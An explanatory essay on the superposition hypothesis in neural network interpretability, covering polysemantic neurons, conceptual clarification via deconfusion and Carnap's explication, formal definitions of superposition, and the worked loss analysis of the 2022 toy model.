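# The superposition hypothesis as a case of conceptual clarification in neural network interpretability

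## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and what it means to clear up a confusion

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, nobody knows at the outset how a trained network gets from a photograph to the label "cat", or from half a sentence to the next word. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by studying the internal workings of trained networks. One of its central ideas, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition* and showed it at work in very small networks. They were addressing a puzzle that had occupied the field for some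 years, partly for lack of facts and partly for lack of clear concepts. The lack of clear concepts makes the episode a useful case for studying how researchers clear up a confusion.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. To get each entry of the new list, the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through an activation function. A standard activation function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. If the incoming numbers are 0.5 and 2 and the weights are 3 and −1, the sum is −0.5 and the ReLU outputs 0. Each entry of the new list is called a neuron, its value on a given input is its activation, and the layer's full list of values is the activation vector.

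In an invented layer with three neurons, a photograph of a cat's face produces the activation vector (3, 4, 0), the front of a car produces (3, 0, 4), and a page of print produces (0, 3, 4). Each vector is an arrow in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

A direction in this space assigns a weight to each neuron. The dot product measures how strongly an activation vector registers along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the cat's face and the direction (4, 4, −3), this gives 3×4 + 4×4 + 0×(−3) = 28. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 3, which is the activation of the first neuron, so a single neuron is a special case of a direction. Two directions are perpendicular, or orthogonal, when their dot product is zero, and any vector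 that lies along one then has a dot product of zero with the other.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Dot product with (4, 4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 3 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| Front of a car | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Page of print | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Every neuron in this layer is active for two of the three inputs. Someone who studied only neuron 1 would find that it responds to cats and cars, and might spend a long time looking for what they have in common. The layer still separates the three inputs, and the direction (4, 4, −3) picks out the cat exactly, because it is perpendicular to the other two vectors. Such a direction exists because three properties share three dimensions. With a fourth property, there is in general no direction perpendicular to all the others, and this is the situation the superposition hypothesis concerns.

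Even if any direction can carry meaning, Elhage and colleagues give a reason to look at neurons. They start with a word embedding, the list of numbers that a language model attaches to a word. One can transform the embedding with an invertible matrix and put the inverse matrix into the next set of weights, and the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect any single axis of the embedding to be special. An activation function like the ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call the axes in this case a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for axes that belong to one. A privileged basis makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that a neuron stands for one thing.

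### Clean neurons and mixed ones

Some neurons seem to represent one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found neurons in an early layer that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They supported this reading with seven kinds of evidence. For example, they generated images that strongly excite such a neuron, and the images contained curves. When they rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron, its response gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also set weights by hand to carry out the curve-finding procedure they believed the network used, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones. They concede that none of this rules out a rare second trigger, but it is much stronger evidence than a few pictures would be.

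A later layer of the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that Olah and colleagues generated for this neuron show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. This is evidence against the neuron tracking a visual quality that all three share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. A neuron that responds to a single property is monosemantic.

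Polysemantic neurons make it very hard to explain a network by tracing its connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to compiled code and the activations to the program's variables. A reader who does not know what the variables hold cannot make sense of a line of the code.

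Estimates of how common mixed neurons are vary a lot with the method. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for the logical formula of up to ten labelled visual concepts that best matched each neuron of an image classifier. The formulas sometimes corrected a misleading label. For example, an apparent detector of bullrings turned out to respond to fields in general. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons and found that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones.

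That count covered only the strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined the whole range of activation, again with 128 random neurons, and the polysemantic share rose to about 85%. Some of the rise may not reflect real polysemanticity, because at some activation levels the best formula was often just a list of colours, and weak activations tended to pick up the surroundings of whatever object activated the neuron strongly. Still, a neuron that seems to respond to one kind of thing at its strongest activations can look quite different at weaker ones.

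The problem appeared to be worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a later Anthropic paper, describes in its summary a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Softmax Linear Units*, human evaluators looked at passages, usually 20, on which a neuron fired strongly. They had a minute or two to decide whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. About 35% of the neurons in ordinary models passed this test.

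A third of all neurons passed this test, yet in *Toy Models of Superposition* much the same team wrote that clean neurons seem rare in large language models. The test was generous, which partly explains the gap. Evaluators saw only strong activations, and the team later added a note saying that this had made it more pessimistic about the measure. One evaluator, who was less willing to overlook small activations, passed only about 20% of neurons. A much lower figure comes from a test in which GPT-4, a large language model, wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of its predecessor GPT-2. According to *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2%) captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activity, though a neuron can fail this test because the explanation was poor.

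Researchers may still have become too pessimistic about neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's workings as sparse autoencoders, the learned substitute for neurons that many researchers turned to after 2022. A description is sparse if a few units can account for a given behaviour, though each of those units could still respond to several things.

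### What researchers could not answer

By 2022 it was established, at least in outline, that some neurons are clean, others are mixed, and the proportions differ between models. Nobody could explain why. The privileged basis gives a reason to expect properties to line up with neurons, but it applies to the cat-and-car neuron as much as to the curve detectors, so it can't explain the difference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* opens with the question of why properties line up with neurons only some of the time, and why some models and tasks yield many clean neurons and others hardly any.

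It was also unclear whether the mixing was a defect, an illusion or something useful. It might be an accident of training with no function. It might be an illusion, if the neuron tracks a single property that the researcher does not recognise. A reader's comment on *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction becomes more active when the system gets warmer, but also when two separated gases mix, so the researcher records it as polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues take this possibility seriously in *Softmax Linear Units*. For cats and cars, they prefer the plainer reading that the neuron responds to unrelated things, because each is easy to understand on its own and they have no visible connection.

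The third possibility is that representing unrelated things with the same neurons lets a network use fewer of them. Olah and colleagues had found one suggestive case in InceptionV1, which has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. An inability to tell cars from dogs can't explain this, because the network had a clean car detector one layer earlier. Olah and colleagues named the phenomenon superposition and guessed that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. But this was one circuit in one network, and their explanation of why training would favour superposition was a conjecture.

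*Softmax Linear Units* added an experiment. The team replaced the usual activation function with one that preserves activity concentrated in one neuron and damps activity spread over many. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through nearly unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. More neurons became readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the activations, restored the performance, and about 60% of neurons still passed the quick test in all but the largest model. The original loss of performance suggests that spread-out activity is more than noise, but badly scaled activations could also have caused it. The team had that problem in mind when it first tried normalisation, and later came to suspect that the rescaling lets the small, spread-out signals back in. The paper rates its results as moderate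 evidence for superposition and states that "very little is known about why polysemanticity occurs". It adds that many in the field had favoured the hypothesis because it seemed intuitively more compelling than the alternatives.

These questions rested on a more basic one about what researchers should study. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *Zoom In* made "features" the fundamental unit of a network and identified them with directions, often with individual neurons. Its glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which means anything that assigns one number to each input. Every neuron meets that definition, whether it responds to one thing or to several unrelated things, and so does every direction, even a useless one. The glossary therefore needs a separate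 entry for a "meaningful" feature, one that responds to a property somebody can articulate.

Without an agreed unit, the meaning of "polysemantic" is unsettled too. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then combines the two in neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues count such a neuron as responding to one thing, a dog's head in any pose. That seems right, but it relies on a prior sense of which cases belong together, and nobody had said where that sense should come from for cases less familiar than dogs. *Zoom In* quotes an interview with the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

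### Deconfusion and explication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the risks of advanced AI. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's Nate Soares calls clearing up this kind of confusion "deconfusion", which he explains as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he could think about infinity coherently, without Georg Cantor's talent, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

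In this example, clearing up a confusion includes putting the understanding into a form others can use. Michael Faraday had largely correct intuitions about electromagnetism, but he could pass them on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell then put them into a few lines that anyone who knew the mathematics could use. By this standard, a researcher who has the right picture of what neurons do but hasn't conveyed it to others has only partly cleared up the confusion.

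The definition gives no test for whether a confusion has been cleared up. People who talk nonsense by accident usually don't notice, and a new vocabulary can make them feel they understand a topic when they don't. Soares admits that the deconfusion in MIRI's own results was visible mostly through abstract arguments, with little demonstration.

Adam Shimi, whose 2021 post is listed first on the *Deconfusion* topic page of the forum LessWrong, makes the idea easier to check by tying it to a purpose. To deconfuse a notion is to break it down into ideas that people already understand better, for the sake of some application, even if the application is only curiosity. The goal is a version of the original intuition that helps with that application, and the test is whether the work gets easier. On this account, the concept has no essence to discover. Shimi reserves the term for notions that no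 textbook explains yet, which excludes the ordinary confusion of a student who has not read the textbook. For the mixed neurons, the application is reverse engineering, which means splitting a layer's activity into parts that a person can understand one at a time.

Philosophers had a more explicit version of this long before, which Rudolf Carnap called explication. In 1950 he described the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The old concept is called the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, reconstructs the procedure in two steps. First one clarifies the explicandum informally, with examples of where it clearly does and does not apply. Then one states explicit rules for using the explicatum within the theory it is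 meant for.

Carnap judges the result by four criteria, each a matter of degree.

- **Similarity.** It must be possible to use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters, though some cases may change sides. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales. Biologists replaced it with a concept, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", that leaves whales out.
- **Exactness.** The rules for the new concept must be more precise than those for the old. "Warm" gives way to a temperature in degrees.
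- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should let people state many general laws. This is why the loss of the whales was worth it.
- **Simplicity.** This comes last, and decides between candidates that do well on the other three.

On Carnap's view, a concept can have several explicata for different purposes, and none of them is the single correct one. Later work can sharpen any of them.

Carnap's own work contains a case of the kind Soares describes. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, but a few principles about confirmation that seem plausible together imply that every statement confirms every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, explains that he solved this by separating two concepts that shared one word. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if the hypothesis's probability given the evidence is above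 some threshold, and incrementally if the evidence raises that probability. With a threshold of 0.8, evidence that lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.90 confirms the hypothesis absolutely but not incrementally. Some of the principles hold for one concept and some for the other, and the absurd conclusion follows only if we treat the two concepts as one.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace a troublesome concept is "to change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that the original problem often arises from the imprecise language used to state it, so replacing it with a clearer question is progress. Which of them is right in a given case depends on whether the people who asked the old question can recognise the new one as what they were after. The requirement that the new concept be similar to the old one is meant to ensure that they can.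 The risk of changing the subject is real with neurons, because a researcher who asks what a certain neuron stands for may get an answer about directions.

Superposition has to meet the same four criteria. To be similar enough to the old notion of a mixed neuron, the concept must still cover the cat-and-car neuron and allow for the curve detectors. It is exact if two researchers studying the same network can agree on whether it applies, which requires knowing what they are counting. To be fruitful, it must lead to general claims about when mixing occurs and to methods that nobody would have tried without it. Simplicity matters only if a rival meets the other three criteria equally well, and in 2022 the rivals were little more than guesses.

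## What superposition is and what it is not

Elhage and colleagues define superposition within a scale of four increasingly strict properties. A layer's representation can be decomposable, linear, free of superposition, and aligned with the neurons. They expect most representations in neural networks to be decomposable and linear, but only some to be free of superposition or aligned with the neurons.

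### Four properties of a representation

A representation is decomposable if we can break it down into features whose meanings do not depend on the values of the other features. Suppose a network sees one coloured shape at a time, with four possible shapes and four possible colours. It could give each of the 16 combinations an unrelated activation vector. Someone who knew the vectors for "red triangle" and "blue square" would then know nothing about the vector for "red square". In a decomposable representation, redness contributes the same thing whatever the shape, so there are only eight things to learn. The difference grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four possible values each have 40 values in total, but over a million combinations. Elhage and colleagues consider decomposability the most important of the four properties, because it lets people reason about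 a model without holding all of it in their heads.

Linearity also requires that each feature i have a direction W_i in activation space and that the activation vector be the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the features' values. This sum is Wx, where W is the matrix with the directions as its columns. The features can be very complicated functions of the input, and only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be linear. Some decomposable codes fail this condition. For example, a single neuron can store two numbers between 0 and 1 by keeping one decimal place of the first and writing the second after it, so that 0.3 and 0.62 become 0.362. Both numbers are still there, but the next layer starts by computing weighted sums, which can't extract them. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes much.

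The linear representation hypothesis is that networks use this additive format. It puts no limit on the number of features, but a layer without superposition can have no more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues informally describe superposition as having more features than dimensions. Their formal definition is that a linear representation exhibits superposition if the matrix WᵀW is not invertible. This matrix has a row and a column for every feature, and its entries are the dot products between the features' directions. If it is invertible, which requires at least as many dimensions as features, a linear calculation recovers every feature value exactly. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so a dot product with one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others. This false signal is called interference.

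A representation is aligned with the neurons if every feature's direction runs along the axis of a single neuron. It is partially aligned if each direction involves only a few neurons. Both ideas make sense only if the layer has a privileged basis.

Elhage and colleagues use these distinctions to propose why some neurons respond to a single feature and others to several. The activation function encourages features to align with individual neurons, while a shortage of dimensions pushes them out of alignment. On this account, curve detectors appear where the activation function has more influence, and neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars appear where the shortage has more.

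### How more features than dimensions can fit

In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, but many more fit if small overlaps are allowed. The overlap between two directions, represented as vectors of length 1, is their dot product. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If no pair may overlap by more than a fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are very likely to be almost perpendicular. Their typical overlap is about 1/√m, and the chance of exceeding a fixed tolerance shrinks exponentially as m grows. In 10,000 dimensions there is room for tens of billions of directions with no cosine above 0.1.

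Some overlap is unavoidable, however. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the Welch–Rankin bound, a classical result that among n directions in m dimensions, at least one pair has an overlap, ignoring its sign, of √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this is 0.03, so a feature active at strength 1 might produce a false signal of 0.03 in the readout of another. A threshold can filter that out, but the false signals of several active features add up. With 50 active features, the total is typically about 0.2 if the signs are random, but 1.5 if they are all the same, which is more than the signal from a real feature of strength 1.

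The number of features that can be active at once therefore matters as much as the number of directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout of the 2022 toy model, which takes the dot product with every direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The bias is negative here, so it works as a threshold. They assume that features are either on or off and that their directions are well spread out. If the features switch on at random, the readout almost always identifies the active ones, even when on the order of m/log n are active. Their guarantees cover only on the order of √m active features if the readout has to succeed for every possible combination.

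For some combinations, no readout can succeed. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Equal amounts of the three colours cancel out, so a dark red with red, green and blue values of (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with values of (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the three colours may be present, each point represents only one mixture.

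Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies this kind of recovery. In general, n unknown numbers can't be recovered from fewer than n weighted sums of them. But if at most k of the numbers are non-zero, a number of sums proportional to k log(n/k) is enough, and in various settings no method works with fewer. In a network, the n feature values correspond to the unknown numbers and the m dimensions of a layer to the sums.

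This formula again seems to allow exponentially many features, and for a fixed k it does. In the toy model, however, k is not fixed. Each feature has a probability p of being present, so about pn features are present at once, and k grows with n. Substituting k = pn into m ≥ C·k·log(n/k), where C is a constant, gives

m ≥ C·p·n·log(1/p), and therefore n ≤ m / (C·p·log(1/p)).

If p is fixed, everything on the right except m is constant, so the maximum number of features is proportional to the number of dimensions. Doubling the width of the layer at most doubles the number of features it can hold, because each added feature is present on a fraction p of the inputs and takes up room whenever it is present. The maximum is higher when features are rarer. It rises by a factor of about 6.7 when p falls from 1% to 0.1%, whatever the value of C.

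Elhage and colleagues prove a version of this limit for their toy model, assuming that W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Real networks probably can't reach the limit, because a compressed-sensing algorithm can solve a new optimisation problem for every input, while a network's next layer has only one matrix multiplication and an activation function. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result by Garg and colleagues on an even simpler readout, a single linear map. For such a map to recover every combination of k active features to a given accuracy, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of k.

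### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, but a layer can have such neurons without superposition. Suppose two features in a two-neuron layer have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45° gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron now responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so taking the dot product of the layer's activations with each direction recovers that feature's value without error. Shi and colleagues conclude from this case that a definition of superposition must refer to the directions of features, not the responses of neurons.

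The invented layer with the cat, the car and the page of print is similar, with three features in three dimensions. In layers like these, a change of coordinates can give every feature its own coordinate, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

Neurons can also come to represent several features by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) show this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and call it incidental polysemanticity. Because a network starts with random weights, a few features will begin on the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap. They trace the effect to several causes, including noise in the neurons and regularisation, a penalty added during training to keep the network simple. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper's proof covers simplified settings, and its experiments find the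 effect in trained models. The overlap should survive most easily when the two features never occur together, because then it causes no errors for training to correct.

A network could have both incidental polysemanticity and superposition. The difference matters for anyone who wants to get rid of mixed neurons, because widening the layer relieves a shortage of dimensions but need not remove mixing that arose by chance when the layer already had enough.

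*Polysemanticity or Polysemy? (2026)* points out another possible source of error, which affects language models. A neuron that is active on "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about loans seems to respond to two unrelated concepts but may only be responding to the word. Earlier studies of polysemantic neurons had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form.

Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. A word embedding has no neurons in the strict sense, but Elhage and colleagues note that it can still hold more features than it has dimensions.

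### Adding recovery to the definition

The formal criterion of 2022 has a different weakness. It is met whenever there are more features (n) than dimensions (m), regardless of what the network has learned, because WᵀW is then an n × n matrix whose rank cannot exceed m, so it is not invertible. The smallest example has two features and one dimension, so W consists of two numbers. If W = (1, 0), the layer stores the first feature and drops the second, so the criterion is met although nothing is in superposition. Elhage and colleagues themselves describe this solution as throwing the extra feature away, and contrast it with W = (1, −1), where the layer stores both features in opposite directions. The informal phrase "more features than dimensions" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can refer to the features in the data or to the features that the layer represents.

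Ignoring features whose weight is zero would not fully solve the problem. With W = (1, 1), both features have non-zero weights, but the layer stores only their sum, so a value of 1 does not show which feature is present. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated that two roughly equal positive weights like these work best in the toy model when both features are important and often present.

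A better definition comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They consider layers with fewer dimensions than there are features in the data, and they measure recovery with the coefficient of determination, R². This is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the feature. It is 1 if the recovery is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

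- **Interference.** The direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set.
- **Recoverability.** A single decoder, which can be any function of the activation vector, recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

The table applies both criteria to the three cases, assuming that each feature has an independent 1% probability of being on and that ε is 0.05.

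| W | What the layer stores | WᵀW invertible? | Best R² for the second feature | In superposition under the 2026 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x₁ | No | 0 | No |
| (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | No | 0.5 | No |
| (1, −1) | x₁ − x₂ | No | about 0.99 | Yes |

Shi and colleagues work through the last case in detail. A decoder with a ReLU reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. It makes a mistake only when both features are on, because they then cancel out and look the same as when both are off. This happens once in 10,000 inputs. The best linear decoder has an R² of only 0.5, however rare the features are. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, because some decoder reaches the required accuracy but no linear one does. Researchers who test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to the activations, can therefore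 get a poor score for a feature that is almost perfectly recoverable.

In linear superposition, a linear decoder is accurate enough, which is possible when features are correlated. If one feature always equals the average of two others, two dimensions are enough to recover all three exactly. The overlap between their directions then helps reconstruction, because each feature carries information about the others. Prieto and colleagues use records of which words appear in passages of real text, and give the example of "December" helping to reconstruct "Christmas". On their account, even principal component analysis, the standard linear method of compressing data, can be a form of superposition.

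This changes what counts as superposition. Elhage and colleagues had used a linear model as their example of a network without it. Carnap's criterion of similarity allows such a change if the new concept is more fruitful, and this one does draw attention to helpful overlaps. It also makes it less clear what counts as a separate feature. A feature that is always the average of two others may be a third feature or only another description of the two, and the definition does not settle which because it starts from a given list of features.

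The interference condition is also very weak. Two directions in a trained network are almost never exactly perpendicular, so two features that overlap by a thousandth in a layer of 1,000 dimensions can meet it. Shi and colleagues therefore add a measure, the packing degree, which is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions, divided by the number of dimensions. For W = (1, −1) it is 2. Suppose instead that a layer has two neurons and two features, and training happens to put both features on one neuron with opposite signs, leaving the other unused. WᵀW is not invertible, but the packing degree is 1, so the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions.

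A packing degree above 1 comes closest to the original idea of superposition. The packing degree depends on the tolerance, how often the features occur and which decoders one allows, so the weights alone do not determine whether a layer is in superposition. For example, the packing degree of W = (1, −1) falls from 2 to 0 if one allows only linear decoders.

### Distributed codes, disentanglement and superposed models

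Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers had long spoken of "distributed representations", and Elhage and colleagues distinguish two things the term can mean. They use an example from a 1989 article by S. J. Thorpe, with four shapes and four colours. A local code has 16 neurons, one for each combination of shape and colour. One distributed code has four neurons for shape and four for colour, so it is decomposable and involves no superposition. Another numbers the combinations in binary, from 0000 to 1111, with one neuron per digit. Four neurons then represent 16 items, which corresponds to superposition.

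The binary code works only if items appear one at a time. If items 0101 and 1010 appear together and their activations add up, the result is 1111, the code for a different item. Elhage and colleagues say their approach differs from the neuroscience they had read mainly because they treat the chance of features occurring together as central. A network can tolerate extreme superposition if it only ever has to represent one item at a time, but if it may have to represent all of them at once, it can avoid interference only by not using superposition.

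The code with eight neurons cannot distinguish a red triangle next to a blue square from a blue triangle next to a red square, because both activate the same neurons. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and the theory of superposition does not address it. Spreading every feature over many neurons is not by itself superposition either, since the rotated perpendicular code does this without superposition.

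Some research on generative models, which produce new images or other data, aims for disentanglement, where each axis of a model's internal space controls one factor, such as the rotation of an object or the lighting. Of the four properties, this goal corresponds to alignment with the axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that this work often assumes a small number of important factors. They suggest that disentanglement may be difficult because a model may also benefit from a very large number of rare and individually unimportant features, which would give it a reason to use superposition.

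The word "superposition" had another use in the field. Cheung and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a single set of weights can hold several complete and independent models. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one. Their models overlap within the weights, whereas the superposition hypothesis concerns features of the input that overlap within a layer's activations.

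## How the 2022 toy model shows superposition arising

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so nobody can compare their number with the width of a layer. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features. They trained very small networks on artificial data, then read from the weights which features each network had stored and in which directions.

### The set-up

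Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In most experiments the features are independent and all have the same density, p = 1 − S. The list stands for the activations of an imagined larger network with a separate neuron for every feature. Elhage and colleagues made the features rare to match real data, where most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

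The network has to pass these n numbers through a layer with only m dimensions and then reconstruct them.

1. It computes h = Wx, a list of m numbers. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value.
2. It computes x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Entry i of Wᵀh is the dot product of h with W_i. The network adds a bias b_i to it and applies the ReLU.
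3. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, L = Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)², which adds up the squared errors over all features and inputs. The importance I_i says how much an error on feature i counts.

A second matrix could in principle reconstruct the input better than Wᵀ. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a post on the model's design, explains that Wᵀ would undo W exactly if the feature directions were perpendicular and of length 1, so it should be close to the best choice when they are almost perpendicular. Using Wᵀ also makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature.

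A positive bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store, which is a better guess than zero. When the network does store a feature, a negative bias acts as a threshold that removes small amounts of interference.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU. Such a model was already known to behave like principal component analysis, so here it keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. Any superposition in the other network must therefore be due to the ReLU.

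### Benefit and interference

The loss of the linear model has a simple form, which Elhage and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues:

L ~ Σ_i I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_j · W_i)²

The first sum is what the network can gain by storing features. A feature contributes I_i to this sum if its direction has length 0 and nothing if the length is 1. The second sum is interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative. In a linear model, storing more features than there are dimensions always adds at least as much to the second sum as it removes from the first, so superposition never lowers the total.

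With the ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are active at once. If 20 features each have a density of 1%, about 82% of inputs contain no active feature, 16.5% contain exactly one, and fewer than 2% contain more. Inputs with one active feature therefore account for most of what the network can gain or lose. When the active feature has the value 1, adding up the loss over the possible choices of that feature gives

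Σ_i I_i(1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

The two sums are the same as before except for the biases and the ReLUs, but positive and negative overlaps now affect the second sum differently. If feature i is active, feature j is absent, and W_j points more than 90° away from W_i, the dot product is negative and the ReLU correctly outputs zero for feature j, so the negative interference causes no error. A positive overlap of 0.1 also causes no error if b_j is −0.1, though W_j must then be slightly longer to keep the output for feature j from being too low when that feature is present.

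Sparsity matters because none of this holds when several features are active at once. Negative interference from one active feature then lowers the reading of another, and small positive overlaps can add up to more than the threshold removes.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features, one dimension and no bias, is enough to show the whole trade-off. W then consists of two numbers, and three choices of W are worth comparing.

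With W = (1, 0), the network stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second. The second feature is present with probability p, and its value when present is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average square of such a value is 1/3, so the average loss is p/3.

With W = (1, −1), h is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the output for the larger feature is too low by the value of the smaller one, and the output for the smaller feature is 0, so both errors equal the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

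With W = (1/√2, 1/√2), both outputs are the average of x₁ and x₂. Each is wrong by half the difference between the features, and the average loss is p/3 − p²/4.

| W | Average loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.8 | Average loss without the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | p/3 | 0.033 | 0.267 | p/3 |
| (1, −1) | p²/3 | 0.003 | 0.213 | 2p/3 |
| (1/√2, 1/√2) | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 | 0.107 | p/3 − p²/4 |

At a density of 10%, the opposed pair has a tenth of the loss of the network that drops a feature. It is the best of the three networks when the density p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Without the ReLU it is the worst at every density, because each active feature then produces a spurious negative value in the other's output.

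The third choice, two similar positive weights, was missing from the original analysis by Elhage and colleagues. In his comment, Tom McGrath found it by working out the exact loss for every pair of weights, again without a bias. He used the name "confused feature" regime for the region where this solution has the lowest loss and the network outputs the same number for both features. The solution's advantage comes partly from leaving out the bias. A network that drops the second feature but has a bias can output that feature's average value, p/2, which also lowers its loss to p/3 − p²/4.

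The less important a feature is, the rarer it must be before storing it in an opposed pair lowers the loss. Suppose the second feature counts only a tenth as much as the first. Dropping it then gives a loss of p/30, while the opposed pair gives 1.1p²/6, since the second feature also adds error to the first. The opposed pair therefore has the lower loss only if p is below about 18%.

### What the trained networks did

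These calculations give the best weights, but training may not find them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the density from 1 to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They compared the results with the exact losses of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

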